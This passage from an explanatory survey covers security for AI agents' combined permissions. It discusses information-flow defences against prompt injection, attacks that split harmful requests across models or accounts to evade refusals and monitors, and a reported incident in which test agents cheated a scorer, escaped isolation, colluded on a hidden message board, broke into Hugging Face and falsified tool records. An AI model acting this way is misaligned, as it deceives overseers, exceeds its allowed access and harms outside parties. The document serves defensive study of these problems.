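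The symbol ∩ means that only destinations common to all the sets remain. Pass(t) is the widest budget that the tool's description allows for its output. If the summarising tool removes nothing further, the budgets in the salary example might be as follows:

| Value | User's screen | Finance team | Outside mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | yes | yes | no |
| Industry figures from the web | yes | yes | yes |
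| Summary of both | yes | yes | no |

An intersection contains only what all its sets share, so summarising or reformatting data can't restore permission to send it in outside mail. ChainCaps allows a call only if every source that contributed to it allowed that destination from the start. The only exception is a single-use signed token, which releases particular data for one particular request.

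ChainCaps runs as a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that intercepts every call. It can't determine which parts of the context the model used to write a message, so it keeps a budget for the whole context and narrows it whenever restricted data enters. Everything the model writes afterwards inherits the narrower budget.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks, three times each, with and without ChainCaps. Fifty-six tasks included an attack aimed at moving restricted data to a forbidden destination or using it to authorise an action there. The other 26 were legitimate work, such as compiling reports and sending approved messages. Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the legitimate tasks.

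| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with it | Honest tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The loss of usefulness looks small here, since one failure in 26 tasks would give 96%. But ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set of honest tasks. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%. As with the lock, a reset is safe only if the agent also forgets what it has read or its saved notes keep their budgets.

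The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. Jiang and colleagues compared descriptions written with different amounts of care:

| Who wrote the descriptions | Attacks blocked | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| Authors using a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Authors without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

The blocking rates match 11, 10 and 3 attacks blocked out of 11, so this test may have been small. Even so, careless descriptions did worse in both respects, letting most attacks through and stopping half of the honest work.

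Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to explicit flows, in which data visibly moves from one call to another. ChainCaps doesn't cover information hidden in the model's internal state, or a malicious tool that conceals what it does. It also can't track data where the proxy can't monitor it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used code execution, for example by writing a script to run later or passing data between commands inside a shell. The proxy records one call to the shell, but not what each command does with the data.

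Grants E, A and J create the same gap for the company, because a script running under the job's account can read and mail records without going through the proxy. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding operating-system inspection or network monitoring. The company could also run the job in a sandbox with no outside connection, which would block this route to LEAK whatever the script contained.

### A policy for the whole session

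The Dynamic Security Control Compositor, by Schneider and colleagues, tracks sensitivity for a whole session instead of for each value. Every tool has a policy that sets its sensitivity level (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), the network zones where it may run and whether it can send data out. Before the session starts, the system combines the policies of all the tools the agent requested. The combined policy has the highest sensitivity level, the strictest controls, the shortest time limit and only the zones common to all the tools. If it is contradictory, the agent doesn't get that set of tools.

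This first phase limits which permissions the agent is granted, while the second limits how the agent can use them by raising the session's level whenever it opens something more sensitive. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employee salaries. The query succeeds, but when the agent next tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

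The first phase has two modes. In clearance mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. In taint mode, a tool with lower clearance may process sensitive data, but the data keeps its sensitivity level and still can't leave the organisation. Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of the 16 policies that govern their catalogue of 32 tools.

| Mode | Pairs of policies blocked | Triples blocked |
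|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Taint | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These rates depend on the catalogue, and they don't show how many of the blocked combinations were dangerous. In both modes, the policy for sending email is incompatible with all 15 others, so an agent with R and M would never start, even though a company might well want such an agent to answer customers' questions. Schneider and colleagues argue that a blocked honest task is easier to fix than a leak. That is a fair argument for strict defaults, but they demonstrated the second phase on only three scenarios and did not measure how many real tasks an agent could still finish.

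### When every label becomes restricted

Labels that can only become stricter eventually restrict most of what an agent does, a problem known as label creep. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls in random order, and four of them read restricted data. On average, the first of the four comes at position 21/5 = 4.2. If that call and every later one count as restricted, an average of 16.8 of the 20 calls are restricted, or 84%.

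In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation without a language model to test how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce this. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, divided the calls among several agents, and counted the calls made under a restricted label.

Connecting agents directly left fewer calls restricted, because an agent that merely passes on restricted data becomes restricted itself. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of restricted calls by about five percentage points over direct connections. Using more agents also lowered the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, and even the best arrangement left many calls restricted.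 Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems need declassification, a controlled way to lower a label.

One option is to check whether a message actually reveals anything restricted. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives a checking model every record the agent has touched, so it can look for paraphrases, selective omissions and coded references. The checker outputs only "safe" or "blocked", since an explanation could itself leak something about the records. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about its sources. Either approach could let more harmless messages through, but a misjudgement could then cause a leak.

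The usual alternative is to ask a person for approval. In the example, an average of 80% of the 16 calls that read nothing restricted come after the first restricted read. If two of the 16 send mail outside, the agent needs approval for an average of 1.6 messages per task. At 50 tasks a day, someone has to judge 80 messages. The test with paid developers suggests that people easily miss a dangerous request among many routine ones.

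Tests of defences can easily miss this problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026) runs its benchmark either by denying every action that requires approval or by simulating a person's approval. The simulation doesn't account for people who stop reading after many requests. A better remedy is to ask less often, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points to recent work on planning tasks so that fewer steps need approval.

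### Hiding dangerous tools until a task needs them

Risk-aware causal gating controls which tools the model can see. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe each tool by what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The system searches for a route from the current state to the user's goal and scores each route as

number of steps + λ × total risk.

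The risk is 0 for reading, 1 for reversible changes and 4 for actions such as sending mail or deleting files. The company chooses λ, and a higher value lets the system take a longer route to avoid a risky tool. The system shows the model only the tools for the next step, and it hides a risky tool until a trusted step has established a particular fact, such as the recipient's identity.

If a user asks for a summary of an email, the system never gives the agent the tool for sending mail, so an instruction hidden in the email can't trigger it. If the user asks for a reply, the system provides the tool only after confirming the recipient.

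Iyer and Suresh Babu built a benchmark of 182 tasks and 100 tools. They first used a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With λ at 2, the agent completed every task, as it did with all the tools visible.

| Which tools the agent could see | Successful injections |
|---|---|
| All of them | 100% |
| Any whose requirements were met | 75% |
| Only those for the next step, ignoring risk | 25% |
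| Only those for the next step, with risk-aware gating | 0% |

Seven real models gave the same 25% and 0% in the last two conditions. This agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers had built 20 of the 80 attacked tasks so that the simpler filter would reveal a dangerous tool too early, and a model can't call a tool it doesn't have. When the injected text could forge the confirmation, the attack success rate with gating rose to 25%.

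The method also rates each tool separately, and Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that this misses tools that become dangerous in combination. For the office agent, R and W would count as harmless reading, and only M would need authorisation. If a task legitimately requires sending an email to an outside address, M becomes available, and the method doesn't check whether the email contains customer records. Gating therefore protects only tasks that don't need a dangerous tool, and the others still need budgets or labels.

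### Planning before reading

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions in the first place. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on a proposal by Willison to use two separate models. Based on the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that adds further checks, it works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the data the agent will handle. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and under what conditions.
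2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an email or web page, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags before each tool call.

An injected instruction can't add an email step to a program that doesn't have one. If the program sends email, the instruction might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The interpreter can then block the call because the attacker isn't permitted to read the data. The untrusted text also never enters the planning model's context, which limits label creep.

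This design prevents the agent from changing its plan in response to what it reads. A request such as "do what Dana's email asks" is difficult for CaMeL because the necessary steps are in the untrusted text. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL on AgentDojo with its own defence and with Progent, which applies a policy to each call.

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 629 | Honest tasks completed, of 97 |
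|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |

The comparison used adapted versions of the other teams' software, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

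They also found a flaw in the protection. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinator pasted the summary, with the instruction in it, into its request to a second agent. The second agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and mailed the data to an outsider. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

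In 949 attacked cases per model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so on this test CaMeL made it somewhat less useful and no safer. The defence could still help, since the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance and a determined attacker would try others. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the rules about permitted readers, so their results cover only attacks that change which actions an agent takes.

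Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because the plan has to cover whatever the screen might show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with many alternative branches, about 40 per task compared with about four on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of the strongest model they tested, when allowing five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, it solved 31 on the first attempt with the defence and 62 within five. Fides, which calls its planner again at every step, did about as well in a similar test but used roughly 16 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as CaMeL.

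The branches also let an attacker regain influence over the agent without any text being copied. Many of the programs include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker can't add an action to the program but can influence which planned actions the agent takes, much as the secret value in Denning's program determined which step ran. Checking the page's code or asking a second model did not reliably stop such attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a formal language for agents of this kind, reports further weaknesses in CaMeL's defences and finds that some tasks can't be done without relaxing the rules.

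The office agent's protection therefore depends on what its users ask it to do. If someone asks it to summarise the pending scripts, no comment in a script can make it approve one. If someone asks it to approve every script that looks safe, the program already contains the approval step, so a comment only has to make the quarantined model answer "yes".

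## Combinations spread over several agents, accounts and sessions

Locks and labels restrict only the agents whose calls pass through them. Suppose the company gives R to a support agent, W to a research agent and M to a marketing agent. The support team's reviewer sees an agent that can't send records out, and the other two reviewers see agents that have no records to send. Each agent passes its review, and nobody reviews the three together because nobody is responsible for all of them. Reviewers have the same partial view when one person uses several accounts or AI providers, or when an agent does half of a task today and the other half next week.

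### When a group is unsafe

Spera extends the test for a single agent to groups: a group is unsafe if and only if its pooled permissions contain a minimal unsafe set. This assumes that the agents share everything. If the three agents above have no contact with each other, they can't produce LEAK, although R, W and M are all present. The criterion therefore needs a second condition. For members with permissions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, the group is unsafe when

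1. some minimal unsafe set B is contained in A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ, and
2. whatever each step towards the forbidden outcome requires can reach the member who takes that step.

The second condition depends on which way information can travel. Here are three ways to divide R, W and M between two agents:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | What must pass between them for LEAK |
|---|---|---|
| R, W | M | Records, from 1 to 2 |
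| R, M | W | The attacker's instructions, from 2 to 1 |
| R | W, M | Instructions from 2 to 1, then records from 1 to 2 |

The first two divisions need only a one-way connection, but the third needs traffic in both directions. The connection can be a chat, a shared folder or a task list.

The same description applies to sessions if we treat an agent's Monday and Tuesday sessions as two members of a group. Saved notes can connect them, as with the lock that resets each morning, but they carry information only from earlier sessions to later ones. An agent with M on Monday and R and W on Tuesday can't produce LEAK unless it gets M back later.

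Without the second condition, almost every organisation would fail the criterion, since a company's staff and software could do nearly anything to the company if they pooled all their permissions. A program can instead follow the connections from each agent, pool the permissions of every agent it reaches, and compute the closure once for each connected cluster. Ignoring the direction of the connections is cautious because it can only add permissions to the pool. However, it is difficult to know what the connections are.

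### Harmful requests in harmless pieces

People can also divide a harmful request into harmless ones. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) demonstrated this early in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that rarely refused. The capable model did the difficult but harmless part of a task, and the weaker model did the easy but harmful part. When the task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, and neither exceeded about 3% alone. This was the largest gain among the pairs. Mistral 7B gained less, going from about 24% alone to about 50% with Claude 3 Opus. The capable model's safety training didn't fail in these tests, because nobody asked it for anything harmful.

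Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They selected 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. The table shows how often an attacker got the right answer by asking a model directly, and by having a weak model split the question up and combine the replies.

| Model | Asked directly | Question divided |
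|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Dividing the questions helped most with the models that refused most often, and hardly at all with o3-mini, which usually answered anyway. Dividing harmless questions made the answers worse, so the gain came from avoiding refusals rather than from a general advantage of working in small steps. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers would have come from guessing, and the weak model alone did about as well as guessing.

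A monitor that judges one message at a time has little evidence in such cases. Brown and colleagues scored monitors by how often they ranked a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A standard monitor scored 0.60 on the pieces of divided questions, and 0.76 after training on similar examples. They then kept the most suspicious messages from each user's whole history and had a model judge them together. With a small model as judge, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, but with a larger one it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still increased considerably in harder tests.

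The defence also assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's messages to them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it can't by dividing difficult cybersecurity exercises among agents in separate accounts. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the exercises alone but between 36.7% and 40.0% when it directed stronger GPT-5.2 agents, none of which was given the full task. A standard monitor caught nearly every attempt divided within a single conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over accounts.

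Their own monitor groups similar activity from different accounts. When enough suspicion builds up in a group, a second model examines the conversations together. In a separate test, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, against 55% for a standard monitor. Both refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, even if that didn't stop the attack.

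The improvement is useful but modest, and Brown and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve the problem. They also describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 targets. The attackers presented the work as small defensive tasks, and Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

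In July 2026, a group of agents formed without any person organising it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known weaknesses in software. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the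 test would score them so that they could deceive the scorer. The agents were guarding against a possible check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included one.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

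Permissions and security flaws played different parts in the incident:

| Step | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| Setting up the message board | Ordinary permission to install software packages |
| Reaching the internet | A previously unknown flaw in the package store |
| Getting into Hugging Face accounts | Credentials that users had left exposed online |
| Running commands on Hugging Face's servers | Flaws in Hugging Face's systems |
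| Spreading each discovery to other agents | The message board |

The board is the clearest case of a permission that gave more authority than anyone had intended. OpenAI gave the agents access to a shared store so they could install packages, but the store also let them leave messages for each other. An earlier board, in May, worked similarly. The agents built it with credentials OpenAI had given them, "without exploiting a vulnerability".

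The agents started with broadly similar permissions, so pooling those would have produced a set little larger than any one agent's and would not have revealed the danger. They mostly pooled what they acquired later. On 10 July, for instance, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for others to use. A review of a group therefore has to include whatever its members can find or obtain, and update the closure as they obtain it.

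The flaws gave the agents a way out, and the board let hundreds of them use what a few had found. It is harder to say how much this pooling contributed. METR concluded that the agents reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn from the result, which a lone agent would have had no reason to do. But METR also found it hard to tell how much coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. OpenAI reports that two agents independently gained full control of the machine hosting their test, so lone agents could get at least part of the way out.

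People at OpenAI also had only a partial view. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the responders traced it to agents using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic made the store unavailable, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

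Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence, and what had happened became clear only when they compared it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not know who. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its records. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring of its agents' reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

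### How banks restore the overall view

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks must report to the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. If the rule applied to each transaction separately, a customer could easily avoid it by splitting a large sum, so the regulations require banks to add transactions together. A bank counts all the cash it knows one person has deposited during a business day at any of its branches, including deposits others made on that person's behalf. It adds up withdrawals separately.

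Suppose a shop has these transactions:

| Transaction | Cash in | Cash out |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday night deposit, counted as Monday's | $2,500 | |
| Owner's deposit at the main branch on Monday | $4,200 | |
| Employee's deposit for the shop at another branch on Monday | $3,900 | |
| Owner's withdrawal on Monday | | $3,000 |
| Total for Monday | $10,600 | $3,000 |

Each deposit is less than half the $10,000 reporting threshold, but the bank must report the total of $10,600. Most shops with such totals are busy, so the report is not an accusation.

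The daily total still misses some split deposits. An owner who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays below the limit on both days, as does one who deposits $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day. Dividing transactions to avoid a report is a separate crime, called structuring, even if the money is legal. A bank that suspects structuring can file a confidential report of suspicious activity. The Treasury receives reports from every bank, so its investigators can see patterns across banks that no single bank can.

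The offence depends on the person's purpose, which is hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with cheques bought from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The government had shown that he meant to avoid the reports, but not that he knew doing so was illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the requirement to prove that a defendant knew this.

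### What an equivalent for AI agents would need

Permissions can't be summed like cash, so an equivalent for agents would have to pool a group's permissions and compute their closure, meaning everything they allow in combination. It would also need several things that banks already have.

The first is a stable identity. Banks must verify who their customers are, but an email address may be enough to open an account with an AI provider. Agents make this harder because one model can run as thousands of copies. Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, recommends that logs record the person, the agent and the running program separately, along with who delegated each task. Each delegation should also pass on no more authority than the one before. This is a practitioner's advice, not a tested result, but the worked example supports it. If the support, research and marketing agents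 all use one shared account, the company can't tell which of them mailed a record. If they have separate accounts with no recorded owner, it can't tell that the accounts belong together.

Where identities are unreliable, grouping activity by content, as the cross-account monitor of Brown and colleagues does, is a partial substitute. It can connect accounts only if their activity looks alike, and R, W and M look nothing alike.

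The reviewer also needs shared logs that are complete and readable. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents analyse this material, and sometimes took a while to notice those agents' mistakes. Some messages were sent by other routes and weren't in the data. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small tests. An agent should therefore not be able to write to the log that reviewers use to judge it.

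Choosing a time window is harder for agents than for cash. A bank can restart its total each morning, but a script that an agent edited in March is still there in June. The window has to last as long as anything useful from the earlier steps survives. In OpenAI's account, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material on 19 July that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator access. That combination was spread over separate runs, several days and two models. A company can shorten the window by deleting agents' notes, replacing credentials and clearing unfinished scripts when a task ends.

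A monitor can't reread everything indefinitely, so it has to choose what to keep. In the 2025 study, Brown and colleagues found that keeping a user's most suspicious messages worked better than keeping the most recent ones. This method helps only if at least one of the messages that make up the harmful combination looks at least slightly suspicious.

Finally, someone needs the legal right to combine the records. A company can usually do this for its own agents, within the limits of employment and data-protection law. An AI provider can compare its customers' accounts if its terms and the law allow it. Comparing customers across providers is much harder, because each provider would have to disclose conversations to a competitor or to a government. The USA PATRIOT Act has supported similar sharing between banks since 2001 by protecting them from liability, subject to conditions, when they exchange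 information about suspected money laundering.

An offence of structuring would carry over less well. It could deter a person who divides a harmful request among several accounts, but nobody told the agents in the Hugging Face case to pool their discoveries, so no person had the purpose the offence would require. For agents like these, the duty would have to fall on whoever runs them, much as banks must add up deposits.

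### The privacy cost

Most people in a reporting system's records have done nothing wrong. The Treasury received about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal year 2023. Enforcement of the structuring law has also harmed honest businesses. The Internal Revenue Service used to seize bank accounts because of suspicious deposit patterns, and a 2017 audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes found that the money was legal in about nine out of ten cases it sampled. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

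Records of AI use can be far more revealing than cash reports, which give a name, an amount and a few other details. A conversation with an AI model may concern an illness, a divorce or a plan to change jobs. When the Supreme Court upheld the cash-reporting rules in 1974, Justice Lewis Powell warned that even financial records can reveal a person's associations and beliefs, and that wider reporting might go too far. A central log of conversations would also create its own aggregation risk, because anyone who broke into it would get the overall view meant only for reviewers.

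At the 1.47% false-alarm rate in the 2026 test, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them. To check those refusals, its staff would have to read conversations that users thought were private. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more attacks.

Monitoring intrudes much less on privacy when a company monitors only its own agents. To compute the closure for a connected group, the company needs to know which permissions each agent has, what each has obtained since, and which agents can pass things to each other. It can record all of this without keeping the text of customers' messages. A provider has no such records for the public and has to infer what people are doing from what they write. It therefore makes sense for companies to pool records of their own agents' permissions routinely, and for providers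 to share conversations with each other only when they have specific evidence of a serious attack.

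## Formal measures of power, applied to a set of permissions

Computing closures, dividing duties and pooling permission records all start from a list of forbidden outcomes, so none of them will prevent an outcome the company forgot to list. AI alignment researchers have tried to measure power in general, meaning how much an agent could achieve, whatever its goal turned out to be. If such a measure worked for permissions, the company could reject any set of grants that scored too high, without first listing the outcomes it wants to prevent.

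No fixed scores for individual permissions can separate the office agent's safe sets from its unsafe ones. The proof of this doesn't cover POWER and empowerment, because they score a whole set at once. However, an outcome raises either score only if whoever calculates it knows that the agent can reach that outcome. The company would therefore still need its rules about how permissions combine, even if it could drop its list of forbidden outcomes.

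### POWER: how well an agent could do on average

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER for a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that action and the current state of the world. Each state carries a reward, and a discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps away for 0.81.

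For the office agent, a state would record which scripts are waiting, which have passed approval and whether an outsider has the customer records. The grants determine which actions the agent can take.

A goal, in this model, is an assignment of rewards to states. Since the agent's goal may be unknown, Turner and colleagues average over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

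- s is the state the agent starts from.
- R is one possible goal, and R(s) is the reward it gives to the starting state.
- V\*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards that any way of acting could earn from s under that goal.
- E is the average over all goals, drawn from a probability distribution that the user of the formula must choose.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent does not control. The weights on future steps, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ / (1 − γ), so multiplying by the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

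Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A permanently shut-down agent stays in one state and has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. If the agent can stay in its starting state but visit the other only on alternate steps, its POWER is about 0.59 with γ = 0.9.

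The formula assumes that the agent always finds the best way of acting, which can give odd results. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. Likewise, an agent allowed to use a login page can type any password, including the administrator's, so its POWER includes everything the administrator can do.

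Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that uses the policy the agent would actually find. In their example, an agent can end in any of five states, but reaching two of them requires one particular action out of a huge number. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, POWER is 0.5 if the agent acts at random, 0.75 if it can find only the three easy states and 0.833 if it can find all five, even though its permissions are the same in each case. A company using this variant would have to recalculate the score for each new model, just as it has to retest its rules.

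### Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can determine

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the second measure, opens with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to have options.

Empowerment puts a number on such options without mentioning goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), who proposed it in *Empowerment*, borrowed the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication. Imagine that the agent uses its actions to send a message to someone who sees only the resulting state. Empowerment is the largest number of bits that the agent could get across:

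empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, and S is the sensor reading afterwards. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits of information S provides about A. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to the available action sequences.

If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ n, where n is the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Two actions that do the same thing count as one. Unreliable actions count for less. A tool that sets a two-position switch gives 1 bit if it always works, but only about 0.53 bits if the switch ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time.

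### Where the two measures disagree

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary number of steps. Suppose an agent can go from a hall to any of three rooms, and from each room can only return to the hall. After one step it could be in any of the three rooms, so its empowerment in the hall is 1.585 bits. After two steps it must be back in the hall, so its empowerment is 0 bits. The value keeps alternating as the number of steps increases, whereas POWER converges as γ approaches 1.

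They also object that the usual form of empowerment measures only control over the final state. Suppose two agents each visit one of two cities on Monday and one of two on Tuesday. The first can choose freely on both days, while the second's choice on Monday determines where it goes on Tuesday. Each can reach two cities on either day, so both have 1 bit of empowerment at each horizon. Only the first can pursue separate goals for Monday and Tuesday, and POWER with independent uniform rewards gives it the higher score.

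Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says that POWER "seems better" than empowerment as a measure of an agent's power. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, measuring influence over the whole sequence of states easily answers the objection about final states. The objection about time matters for permissions, but it applies to both measures. The office agent needs three calls to reach RUN, so a two-call horizon would miss it, and a low γ would give it little weight. The company has no discount rate for its agent to go by, so choosing γ is about as arbitrary as choosing a horizon.

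### Two tools and a tenth outcome

A small example shows how each measure changes when permissions combine dangerously. One tool sets a file store to locked, read-only or open. Another sets a network connection to off, internal or public. The agent can switch to any setting its tools allow in one step and stay there. If it has both tools, it can use them at the same time.

If the tools are independent, an agent with both can reach 3 × 3 = 9 outcomes. If having both also lets the agent publish the contents of the store, which neither tool allows alone, it can reach ten.

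The agent goes straight to the outcome with the highest reward and stays there. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its POWER is the average value of the highest of n such rewards. The n rewards divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The highest reward is one gap below 1, so its average is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1).

| Tools held | Reachable outcomes | POWER | Empowerment |
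|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Either one | 3 | 0.750 | 1.585 bits |
| Both, if independent | 9 | 0.900 | 3.170 bits |
| Both, if they also allow publication | 10 | 0.909 | 3.322 bits |

Being able to publish the files raises POWER by only 0.009, so a reviewer who saw a score of 0.909 would have no reason to suspect anything.

Empowerment is more helpful because the scores of independent tools add up: 1.585 + 1.585 = 3.170. With publication, the pair has 3.322 bits, or 0.152 more than the two tools have separately. This excess is an interaction term:

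interaction = empowerment of both − empowerment of the first − empowerment of the second

The interaction is zero when the tools are independent, so a positive value means the combination makes something new possible. It can also be negative. If both tools controlled the same switch, the second would add nothing, and the interaction would be −1.585 bits.

The same subtraction doesn't work for POWER. Relative to an agent with neither tool, each tool adds 0.250, and the two together add 0.400 if they are independent or 0.409 if they allow publication. The interaction is negative, at −0.100 or −0.091, because each further option adds less to the best available reward. In this example a reviewer could convert POWER back into a count of outcomes, since 0.900 / 0.100 = 9, and then take logarithms. The measures therefore differ partly in scale.

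### Interactions among more than two permissions

Game theorists have a general version of the interaction term, the Harsanyi dividend. A cooperative game assigns a value v(S) to every set S of players, who in this case are permissions. The dividend of a set is the value it adds beyond what all its smaller subsets contribute. *shapiq* (2024), a paper on interactions in machine learning, gives the formula

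d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

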